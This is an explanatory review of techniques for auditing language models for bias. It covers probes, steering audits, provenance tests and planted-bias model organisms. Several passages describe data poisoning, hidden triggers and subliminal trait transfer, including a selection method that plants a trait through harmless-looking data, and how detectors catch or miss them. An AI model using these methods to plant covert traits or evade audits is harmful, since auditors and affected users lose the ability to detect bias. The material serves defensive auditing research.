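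Outputs also don't show where a fault came from. A commercial system may combine a pretrained model, the adapter's training, written instructions and a filter that blocks certain answers, and an outsider sees only their combined effect. Asking a language model for its reasons helps little, because the reasons it gives are often not the real ones. Without knowing the cause, the developer can do little except train on the failing examples, which may not fix the fault.

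Casper and colleagues add that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out. They think internals could offer better evidence. Suppose an auditor suspects that an assistant tailors its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier could predict from the assistant's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against tailoring than many transcripts that show no tailoring. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that fully analysing a large model is an open problem.

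Suppliers worry that deeper access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors develop their tests on a mock model, then run them on the real one without the weights leaving the supplier's servers. Auditors could also work on the supplier's premises, as nuclear inspectors do.

### Reading gender from activations

The classifier in the politics example is a probing classifier. To build one for gender, an auditor runs the model on CVs from people whose gender is known and saves the activations at one layer. Without changing the model's weights, the auditor then trains a small classifier to predict gender from these activations and checks its accuracy on CVs not used in training.

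Suppose the layer represents each CV with two numbers. Two women's CVs give (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two men's give (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). A probe that answers "woman" when the first number is positive is always right. Whether the model uses gender depends on what its later layers do with that number:

score = 1.5 × second number

score = 0.2 × first number + 1.5 × second number

With the first rule, gender has no effect on the score. With the second, a woman scores 0.8 more than a man whose CV has the same second number. The probe is 100 per cent accurate in both cases.

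In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) identifies this gap as a main limitation of the method. The auditor trains the probe separately from the model, so the probe's accuracy shows what information the activations contain, but not how the model uses it, if at all. He describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example. Learning the property would not have helped the models with their task, yet probes could still predict it from their activations. An adapted hiring model could likewise retain information about gender that it does not use in its decisions.

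This also weakens the politics example. An assistant has to keep track of what the user has told it in order to hold a conversation, so a probe will nearly always detect the user's stated politics. The reassuring result that Casper and colleagues describe will therefore be rare.

### Control tests for probes

A probe may also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. They then calculated

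selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels

If a complex probe scores 97 per cent on the real property and 90 per cent on random labels, its selectivity is only 7 points. A simple linear probe that scores 94 and 55 per cent has a selectivity of 39 points, so it gives better evidence despite its lower accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, still recommends this comparison. Belinkov notes that it suits properties of single words and is harder to apply to whole sentences, let alone CVs.

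High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test this by removing the property and checking whether the model's behaviour changes:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Erase the directions the probe relies on.
3. Repeat with new probes until none does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest answer.
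4. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations.
5. Repeat the experiment with the same number of random directions erased, because any damage to the activations might change the answers.

They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model predicted the right word. Without erasure, it did so about 94 per cent of the time. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Property | Commonest answer | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions erased |
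|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, but erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the effect of erasure. In these tests, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, erasing the information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for erasing random directions, so BERT may use this information slightly in that setting.

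An auditor could erase gender from a hiring model in the same way and count the decisions that change. But the method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may also erase information correlated with gender, such as occupation. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. An auditor who tests only the last layer could therefore miss that a model used gender in an earlier one.

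### A steering audit

Instead of erasing gender, an auditor can change it inside the model and watch the decision. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turned this into an audit procedure:

1. **Find the direction.** They ran the model on sentences with varying amounts of gendered language. The model's own output probabilities showed how strongly it associated each sentence with women or men. They weighted the activations by these scores to obtain a direction running from masculine to feminine, and chose the layer where it worked best. For race, they used texts in African American and white mainstream English.
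2. **Move each input to a neutral point.** They removed explicit mentions of gender or race from the test case, then subtracted whatever signal remained along the direction.
3. **Shift it.** They moved the activation along the direction by a coefficient λ, from −1 (masculine or white) to 1 (feminine or Black) in steps of 0.2.
4. **Measure the change.** They fitted a straight line to the model's decisions at the different values of λ. Its slope is the bias score.

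The second and third steps are

ρ = (h − h₀) · v

h′ = h − ρv + λkv

Here h is the original activation, h₀ is the average activation for neutral texts, and v is the direction, with length 1. The number k scales the shift to the range of gender signals the model normally shows. If h is (2, 3), h₀ is (0.5, 0) and v is (1, 0), then ρ is 1.5 and the neutral point is (0.5, 3). If k is 2, the most masculine version is (−1.5, 3) and the most feminine is (2.5, 3). The second number in h, which might represent the applicant's savings, stays the same.

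Cyberey and colleagues tested models on four simulated tasks: deciding criminal cases from something the defendant said, rating 1,000 loan applicants, admitting students and answering medical exam questions. They used the general models Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in three of the tasks they added a model specialised for law, finance or medicine. For comparison, they ran output tests that changed the group in the text.

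Both methods showed little bias in most models on the admissions and medical tasks, but they often disagreed on credit scoring. Negative figures in the table show how many percentage points less likely the model was to rate women than men as bad risks. The last two columns come from a later test that used first names.

| Model | Steering (per unit of λ) | Gender stated | Most strongly gendered names | Names at least about 90% one sex |
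|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.66 | +1.10 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

Llama looked almost unbiased when tested by stating the applicant's gender, but steering suggested a substantial bias against men. The two methods suggested opposite biases for the finance model and roughly agreed for Qwen, although the paper gives Qwen's stated-gender figure as −1.30 in one place and −1.78 in another.

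The steering figures, however, are slopes, while the others are gaps between two groups. The masculine and feminine ends are two units of λ apart, so Llama's slope implies a change of about 10 points between them. Real applications may rarely differ that much in how strongly the model represents them as masculine or feminine. The first two columns therefore can't show how much of the bias the ordinary test missed.

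### Would better inputs have found the bias?

Cyberey and colleagues checked the credit result by replacing the stated gender with first names. They used American birth records to find what share of the babies given each name were girls. With the most strongly gendered names, Llama's gap rose to 4.26 points, and the finance model's gap changed sign, so its direction matched the steering result.

They take this as evidence that steering finds real bias, and it does support the direction of the effect in all four models. But changing names is an output test that an auditor could have run without access to the weights, so part of the original failure lay in the choice of inputs. Casper and colleagues could reply that this is their complaint, since the auditors' first guess about which inputs to use was wrong and steering gave them a reason to look again.

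The name test also doesn't explain why Llama's gap fell from 4.26 to 1.26 points when the researchers added names that were still at least about 90 per cent male or female, and so hardly ambiguous. The most strongly gendered names may differ in other ways, such as which ethnic groups use them, and those differences may account for some of the larger gap.

The criminal cases raise a harder problem. Here a positive figure means the model convicted more often when it had signs that the defendant was Black. The two steering columns use directions from different collections of text.

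| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, from dialect | Steering, from texts about racial identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (law) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues take the large differences between the output tests as a sign that such tests are unreliable, and point out that the two steering directions always agree in sign. The directions agree less closely in size for Saul, perhaps because they come from different layers. But the output tests may disagree because the models do treat a stated race differently from a dialect. A defendant who speaks African American English and one whose file says "Black" would then face different risks, and a single steering score would hide that difference.

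Three of the models also convicted speakers of African American English slightly less often than speakers of white mainstream English, yet convicted more often when the researchers steered them along a direction derived from those two dialects. Cyberey and colleagues found that the models often associated a sentence with a different group from the one on its label. The direction may therefore reflect the model's associations with race rather than how the speakers actually write. Those associations are worth knowing about, but a court can't use them to determine how the model would treat the actual defendants.

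Steering can also show less bias than an output test. In the admissions task, stating race along with a typical name raised Qwen's acceptance rate for Black applicants by 3.18 points relative to white ones, while the steering scores were 0.88 and 0.14.

### Does a steered activation represent a real applicant?

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under standard assumptions, there is zero probability that any prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering. The number of possible prompts is limited, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering shifts an activation, almost certainly to a point that no prompt produces. In experiments with three small models, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones.

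This matters less for an audit than it may seem. An auditor can still learn something by testing an income of exactly £31,402.17, even though there may be no real applicant who earns that amount. The theorem rules out an exact match between a steered activation and a natural one, but Mishra and colleagues leave open how close the two can be. They also tested directions for refusal and an "evil" persona, not for gender or race.

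It is more useful to ask whether the model processes the steered activation as it would a natural one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how an intervention can combine parts of natural activations into an unnatural one. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also trigger parts of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. The decision may then change as the auditor expected, but for the wrong reason.

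In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can detect such cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could respond to interventions, and the researchers could switch them off to see which results depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

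A common check measures how far the altered activation is from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, reports that its interventions stayed within the normal range of size and direction. In the gender task, two such distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the results that came through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen's own test limits each later neuron to the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. This test worked well (an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00) when the hidden pathway pushed single neurons outside their usual range, but poorly on the larger models when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

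In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one heavily optimised method on a grammar task. Cyberey and colleagues used a simpler method and kept λ within the model's normal range, so their audit is probably less affected. They could check by applying Liu and Chen's test to the steered loan applications. Until they do, a steering score that no realistic application reproduces is a reason to investigate, not proof that the model harms anyone.

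### What training data would add

With the training data, an inspector can look for a bias at its source. The inspector can count how often words for a group appear near words such as "lazy" or "brilliant", the kind of measure that predicted stereotypes in OLMo 2 and Pythia. In a recruitment firm's adaptation data, the inspector can compare how often the firm accepted men and women with the same qualifications.

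The data also show which groups are missing. If the firm's 20,000 past decisions include nobody with a foreign degree, anything the pretrained model learned about such applicants may remain, so the inspector knows to include them in a paired test. This reduces the guesswork that Casper and colleagues object to and requires only the adapter's own records.

Other development records can help trace a fault. If a narrow group of people rated the model's answers during post-training, their prejudices may be the source. If the supplier has tried to correct a bias, inspectors can compare the weights from before and after the attempt to see whether it worked. Casper and colleagues also point out that finding suitable fine-tuning settings can take weeks or months, so having the developer's code and settings makes it much easier to repeat the adaptation from a second pretrained model.

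But a suspicious pattern in the data doesn't prove that the model learned it. Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns in a set of biographies, and this had almost no effect on the bias. Models trained on identical data with different random seeds can also have different stereotypes. And a bias may come from data in which a reader can find no trace of it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

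Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, such as owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers. They then took a "student" that had started from the same model as the teacher and fine-tuned it on the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but it often named owls as its favourite animal.

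*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher model that had a preference for cats. The preference transferred strongly to the student model, and the researchers ruled out the fine-tuning procedure itself as the cause.

It is also fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and none for the more complex opinion that AI is superior to humans. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the student usually shows the trait only if it is given the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in training and testing. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the original prompt and 12.9 per cent with no prompt, against a baseline of 8.9 per cent. An auditor who left out the system prompt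 used in training could miss the trait.

Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, and concluded that it was a side effect of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues corrected this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* in November 2026. When they chose the best learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. With about 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time. Penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values also strengthened transfer in higher-rank adapters, as did more varied data. The cause is therefore not specific to LoRA, but the result is relevant to adapters because LoRA is a common way to adapt large models.

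Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a starting model. Cloud and colleagues thought they must for number lists, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models. Transfer between different models is easier when the teacher answers ordinary questions, even after a filter removes every answer that mentions the preference. But people and language models can often detect subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, so a careful inspector might too.

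A trait can even pass through real data that no teacher wrote. Feng and colleagues describe a method called logit-linear selection, which starts with an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. It scores each pair by

w = [log P(preferred, with s) − log P(rejected, with s)] − [log P(preferred) − log P(rejected)]

Here, s is a hidden instruction, such as one to love owls, and P is the probability the teacher gives an answer. A high score means the instruction makes the teacher favour the preferred answer more. Training a student on only the highest-scoring pairs can give it the trait, although each example may look harmless.

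Most of these experiments concern favourite animals. Feng and colleagues also studied the transfer of a preference for Catholicism, which is closer to a social bias, but a preference expressed in conversation differs from a decision about a job or a loan. A bias can pass to the student in this way only if the teacher also has a trait that the student lacks, so a model trained on text written by an identical copy of itself inherits nothing new.

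Two other findings from 2026 suggest what an inspector should request. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that a teacher's own preference score doesn't fully predict what it passes on, because how its training data expressed the preference also matters. An inspector may therefore need the training data of the teacher that generated the examples. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found a trace of the bias in the gradients that the number lists produced in the parent model, but only when researchers had created the bias by steering the teacher. Finding that trace required both the number lists and the parent model's weights.

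## How to tell an inherited bias from one added later

An inspector can detect a bias by testing the adapted model alone. Tracing the bias to the pretrained model or to the adaptation data requires other models for comparison, because the inspector has to work out what would have happened with different training.

| Models the inspector can test | What the inspector can learn |
|---|---|
| The adapted model | Whether it is biased |
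| Also its pretrained model | Whether the bias existed before adaptation, and how its size changed |
| Also the same pretrained model, adapted on different data | How much the adaptation data matter |
| Also a different pretrained model, adapted on the same data | How much of the bias is inherited |

The last two rows require training a model. Outsiders rarely have the adaptation data, so most can only compare the adapted model with its pretrained version.

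### Before and after adaptation

That comparison has four possible results.

| Pretrained model | Adapted model | Likely explanation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | No bias | There is nothing to trace | The test missed a bias in both |
| No bias | Bias | Adaptation added the bias | The pretrained model had a tendency that its answers did not show |
| Bias | No bias | Adaptation removed the bias | The bias remains on inputs outside the test |
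| Bias | Bias | The adapted model inherited the bias | The adaptation data taught the same bias again |

A bias that appears only after adaptation may still be inherited. In the cross-tuning experiments by Itzhak and colleagues, a belief bias appeared only after instruction tuning, yet its direction depended mostly on the pretrained model. Conversely, a bias that seems to vanish after adaptation may persist on inputs that the adaptation data didn't cover.

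Bias in both models suggests inheritance, but the adapted model may have learned the same bias again from a recruitment firm's own past decisions, as in the earlier example of the engineering posts.

The details of a bias can suggest where it came from. If both models mark down applicants with foreign degrees, but the firm's data include no such applicants, the bias probably did not come from the firm's decisions. If the adapted model penalises graduates of one local college that the firm has always avoided, it probably learned this from the firm's decisions. These clues do not show how much each source contributed.

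### Working out the inherited share

Suppose an inspector wants to estimate how much of the bias in a firm's hiring model is inherited. The model accepts qualified women 8 percentage points less often than equally qualified men. The pretrained model it was adapted from, P, shows a gap of 7 points when prompted to do the same task. The firm won't release its past decisions, so the inspector adapts a different pretrained model, Q, on similar public hiring data. The adapted Q has a gap of 2 points.

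By the causal definition, the inherited part is

8 − 2 = 6 points

or 75 per cent of the gap. The 7 points measured in P do not enter the calculation. Dividing 7 by 8 would assume that adaptation left P's bias untouched and added 1 point to it, and the inspector doesn't know that.

The 75 per cent also rests on assumptions. The most doubtful is that the public data would have had the same effect as the firm's. The inspector changed both the pretrained model and the data, so the 6 points could come from either. Adapting P on the public data as well would help to separate them. If that model has a gap of g points, then

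8 − 2 = (8 − g) + (g − 2)

The effect of using the firm's data instead of the public data is 8 − g, and the effect of starting from pretrained model P instead of Q is g − 2. The choice of pretrained model therefore accounts for 5 of the 6 points if g is 7, but only 1 if g is 3.

Q may have a bias of its own. If the public data added no bias and the 2 points came from Q, then all 8 points are inherited, relative to an unbiased pretrained model. If each measured gap also has a margin of error of 2 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 2.8, so the inherited part could be as small as 3.2 points. Differences between random seeds would widen that range.

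Even with perfect measurements, the other 25 per cent would not be the firm's share of the blame, because some biases arise only when both sources are present. Suppose P has a gap of only 1 point after adaptation on balanced data. Balanced data would then have removed 7 of the 8 points, and a different pretrained model would have removed 6. These total 13 points, more than the original 8, because either change alone would have prevented most of the bias.

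### Asking both models the same question

To measure the gap in P, the inspector has to give a raw pretrained model and a finished assistant the same test. The pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, while the assistant learned in post-training to respond to conversations in a chat template, a layout with special markers.

Sending plain text to both the base model and the assistant can put the assistant at a disadvantage. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used identical prompts for this kind of comparison, then retested 21 instruction-tuned models in their own chat formats because of that concern. But if each model gets the format it was trained on, a difference in scores may come from the format instead of the training.

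*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how well the preferences of Qwen2.5 models matched a reference ordering. At every model size, the instruction-tuned version matched it better than the pretrained one, both in plain text and in the chat format. The size of the difference depended on the format, though. At two model sizes, the chat format made the instruction-tuned model's margin much larger.

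Bladon and Bent ran into several such problems in their study of geopolitical bias. To reduce refusals, they gave the assistants, but not the pretrained models, an extra sentence acknowledging valid views on both sides. Two assistants, Yi and GLM, tended to open their answers with a bracket or a line break, which left almost no probability for the permitted letters A and B. The researchers saw that Yi had moved against China in post-training only after they supplied that opening character.

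The Mistral assistant disfavoured France when questioned in English (a score of −1.46) and favoured it in French (+0.45). These scores cover very different shares of its likely answers, because it put only 9 per cent of its probability on the permitted letters in English, compared with about 60 per cent in French. The difference may therefore not be an effect of language on how favourably the model treats France.

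An inspector can reduce these problems by testing both models in both formats and recording how much probability falls on the permitted answers in each test. If a change appears in only one format, there is only weak evidence that training caused the change.

### Searching for content that fine-tuning added

So far the inspector has known which bias to test for. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents a method for cases where the inspector does not. It is designed to catch sabotage in which an attacker slips a few examples into the fine-tuning data so that the model inserts certain content, such as the name of a country, whenever it does one particular task. The inspector knows neither the task nor the content, but has grey-box access to the fine-tuned model and to the model it started from. In the paper's experiments, the starting model was an assistant that its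 supplier had already post-trained.

The method works as follows:

1. The auditor collects prompts for many tasks. Sun and colleagues used 4,229 prompts covering 141 tasks.
2. The starting model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same prompt and continuation, and the auditor compares their probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. The auditor averages these differences for each task and shortlists the three tasks with the highest averages.
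4. For each shortlisted task, the auditor samples 90 responses from each model. The auditor then looks for words and phrases, up to six words long, that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the starting model's. Words that the model could have copied from the prompt do not count.
5. If such a phrase appears in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's responses, the auditor reports the task and the phrase.

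The comparison in the second step uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ × KL(p, m) + ½ × KL(q, m), where m = ½ × (p + q)

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token, m is their average, and KL is the KL divergence. JS is 0 when the models give identical probabilities and about 0.69 when they have no likely token in common. If the starting model gives each of two words a 50 per cent chance and the fine-tuned model gives them 90 and 10 per cent, JS is about 0.10.

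Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 216 sabotaged models. Each learned from 1,000 normal examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged models | 108 | 108 |
| Sabotaged task is on the shortlist | 73 | 81 |
| Search finds added content when told the task | 64 | 68 |
| Full method reports the right task | 56 | 61 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

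The full method succeeded on 117 of the 216 models, or 54 per cent. Many of its failures were on attacks that barely worked. Of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60 per cent of responses, the method reported the right task for 45.

In each of three runs, it wrongly flagged the same one of 30 clean models. In another set of 48 clean models, it flagged one or two per run. Most of these false alarms came from harmless words that fine-tuning had made common, such as "record" in a task about describing tables of data. The method also depends on the auditor's list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the sabotaged task from the list, it classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean.

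The phrase search needed the starting model's responses for comparison. Without them, it flagged 107 of the 108 sabotaged Llama models, but also 28 of the 30 clean ones. Access to activations did not improve the shortlist. Comparing the two models' activations put the sabotaged task in the top three for at most 29 of the Llama models, while using output probabilities did so for 73.

Adding clean fine-tuned models as a further reference raised the activation result to all 108. However, in the three cases Sun and colleagues checked, the better of these measures also ranked the task first in a clean model trained on it, so it identified what the model had been trained on whether or not anyone had tampered with the data.

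The method finds only what fine-tuning added, which is its main limitation for tracing bias. One attack made a model mention birds in 92 per cent of its poems, but the method missed it because the starting model also used the word "birds" in poems. Inherited bias is an extreme case of this overlap. If both models favour men for engineering jobs to the same degree, their probabilities match and the comparison doesn't reveal the bias. The method would miss every bias inherited unchanged, so a clean result doesn't prove that a model is unbiased.

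The phrase search also works poorly for decisions. If fine-tuning makes a hiring model reject more women, its answers contain no new phrase, because the starting model also outputs "yes" and "no". An inspector could still use the shortlist to find tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model a lot, then run paired tests of both models on those tasks.

### Comparing activations on ordinary prompts

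Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, offer a white-box counterpart. They start with the suspect model and a public "anchor" model, which can be the suspect's own pretrained version. They then train the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts, by minimising

loss = sum over prompts and layers of ‖h(anchor) − h(suspect)‖²

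where h is the list of activations at one layer. The trained anchor imitates the suspect closely on ordinary prompts. But it has had no chance to learn behaviour that such prompts never trigger, so any large difference that remains on other prompts may reveal that behaviour.

To look for such differences, Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, without needing the model to write anything. They had trained one version of Qwen2.5 to write sexist content only when the user's message was openly racist. The group of prompts with hostile remarks about Black people scored 8.3 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Across eight models with planted triggers, some based on Qwen2.5 and others on Llama 2, prompts containing the trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

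They also applied the method to a released model, Qwen2.5. They trained the pretrained version to imitate the instruction-tuned one, and the two still differed sharply on politically sensitive topics about China, by 4.3 or 5.0 standard deviations depending on the measure. When they did the same with Llama 2, those topics scored below average, so the difference is not a general effect of instruction tuning. This agrees with Bladon and Bent's finding that Qwen's preference for China appeared after post-training. The signal was much weaker for DeepSeek, another Chinese model (0.9 or 1.8 standard deviations).

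Haselhorst and colleagues warn that the comparison cannot show whether Qwen's developers intended the change. It also doesn't show how the change affects the model's answers, such as whether the model refuses, changes its tone or favors one side.

The method suits narrow, unusual behaviour and would probably miss common stereotypes. Ordinary prompts often mention men and women, so the anchor would learn the suspect's gender bias during training, unless it already had the same bias.

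Activation patching can instead test what two models share. Besides similar representations of stereotypes, Yahia and colleagues found that disrupting the group word weakened the stereotyped preference by almost the same amount before and after post-training (the difference was at most 0.012). This makes it more likely that the later model kept the earlier one's bias, but it does not show whether the later training data would have produced it anyway.

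### When the parent model is secret

All these comparisons require the inspector to know which model the adapter started from. Some companies do not disclose it, and a company might claim to have trained a model from scratch after fine-tuning someone else's. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a way to identify the parent from outputs alone:

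1. Send the same short random prompts to the adapted model, the candidate parents and some unrelated control models, and record each one's most likely next token.
2. Calculate how often each of the other models chooses the same token as the adapted model.
3. Find the model with the highest agreement. If it is a control, report no parent.
4. If it is a candidate, check that its agreement is significantly higher than that of every other model, with a correction for multiple tests.

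Suppose a candidate agrees with the adapted model on 45 per cent of 3,000 prompts, and the best control agrees with it on 40 per cent. The difference is 3.9 times its standard error, which is strong evidence. With 500 prompts and the same percentages, it would be only 1.6 times its standard error.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of the parents it named were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true parents. Using more prompts helped the method find more parents, but also made it sensitive to small similarities between unrelated models.

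The results also depend on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, the share of correct identifications fell to 55 per cent in one collection of models and below 10 per cent in a more varied one. An inspector studying a medical model should include other medical models as controls, because medical models may give similar answers even when they were developed independently.

The test did better when Li, Zeng and colleagues reran it in *Witness Overlap* (2026). It correctly identified 146 of 160 true parent–child pairs and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

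The test by Nikolić and colleagues does much worse when the candidate parent is a raw pretrained model and the suspect is an assistant, because of the format problem described above. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) compared 770 pairs of models, using raw prompts for the pretrained models and chat templates for the assistants. For pretrained parents, the test's AUC was 0.46, no better than chance. When every model received raw prompts, its AUC across all the pairs was 0.99. An inspector can use raw prompts if the model's weights are public, but a commercial chat service usually adds its own template.

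Zhang and colleagues' own test is less sensitive to format because it uses multiple-choice questions. It uses 40 questions for which the candidate parent confidently picks the same wrong answer, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model rarely does. The test relies on mistakes because any two good models share many correct answers, while related models also share many of these mistakes. With a threshold that allowed 1 per cent false matches, it recognised 87.8 per cent of related pairs, compared with 19.4 per cent for the test by Nikolić and colleagues under the same conditions.

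At that threshold, an inspector who compares a model with 50 unrelated candidates still has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false match, if the errors are independent. Nikolić et al. and Zhang et al. also assume that nobody has altered the model to avoid detection.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, test whether one model descends from another by using the order of the parent's training examples. A model tends to remember examples it saw late in training better than earlier ones. If the order was random, only that model and its descendants should show the corresponding pattern, even if other models were trained on similar data. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and in all but six, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was at most about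 1 in 100 million. The inspector needs the parent's training order, which most suppliers keep private.

Similarity tests have a further weakness. They can show that two models are related, but not which came first. Li and colleagues solve this with a third model from the same family, the "witness", and access to all three sets of weights. They measure the angle between the changes that lead from one model to the other two:

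overlap at A = cos(B − A, W − A)

If a parent model has weights (0, 0) and its two fine-tuned versions have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the changes from the parent are at right angles and their overlap is 0. Measured from the first version, the parent and the second version lie in similar directions, and the overlap is 0.71. The model from which the measured overlap is lowest is therefore probably the parent. Across 176 language models from 16 families, this rule was correct for 95.3 per cent of parent–child pairs, judged against the origins that developers had declared.

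Telling a parent from a sibling (another model adapted from the same parent) was harder, with an average accuracy of 82.4 per cent across the two kinds of pair. If the sibling's developers had removed the parent's bias, an inspector who mistook the sibling for the parent would see no bias before adaptation and a clear bias after it, and would blame whoever adapted the model for a bias it had inherited.

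## Do internal tools find more? Tests on models with a planted bias

Researchers can test whether auditors need internal access by training a model to have a particular bias, hiding the bias from the auditors, and comparing what the auditors find with and without internal tools. Researchers often call such a model a "model organism". Because they know its bias, they can check the auditors' findings against it, which Cyberey and colleagues could not do in their steering audit of credit and court decisions.

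### Planting three clinical biases

In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace planted biases about gender, age and race in Llama-3.1-8B, a general assistant. Their training made the model favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, and low doses for Asian patients, regardless of the clinical evidence.

For each bias, GPT-5.2 wrote 1,500 multiple-choice questions about the chosen group, with the biased option marked as the answer. It also wrote 500 about other patients, with the medically correct option marked, so that the model would learn to treat the groups differently. The biased option was also medically correct in half of the 1,500, to keep training from lowering the model's medical accuracy too much. It was medically wrong in the other half, because the model could otherwise have done well without learning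 the bias.

Wang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the answers alone, so they had not directly taught the models to mention the patient's group when later asked to reason step by step. They trained some adapters with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the marked answer, and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to prefer that answer to a rejected one. They also made weaker versions of the DPO adapters to keep the model closer to the original, setting its weights to W₀ + qBA with q between 0.5 and 0.9.

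They tested each model on 50 questions about the chosen group and 50 about other patients, and kept it only if it gave the biased answer often for the chosen group and much less often for the others.

| Planted bias | Original Llama: chosen group, others | Required: chosen group, others | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women: rheumatoid arthritis | 4.4%, 2.4% | at least 75%, at most 5% | 59 of 162 |
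| Ages 19, 23 and 28: aggressive treatment | 29.6%, 22.8% | at least 60%, at most 30% | 43 of 279 |
| Asian patients: low doses | 25.6%, 24.4% | at least 60%, at most 30% | 61 of 162 |

### How the audit worked

The auditor was an AI agent based on Gemma 4 31B. Wang and colleagues told it that the medical model it was investigating might be biased, but not which bias to look for. It began with ten of the model's answers: three about the chosen group, two about other patients and five to general medical questions. They made the accuracy similar across these three sets so that the agent couldn't find the bias just by looking at what the wrong answers had in common.

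The agent then had up to 15 turns to question the model, including with cases it wrote itself. In some audits it could also spend two turns on the output of an internal tool:

- Honesty steering shifts the model's activations along a direction that separates honest from untruthful statements, and shows the steered answer beside the ordinary one.
- The Jacobian lens translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make the model more likely to produce.
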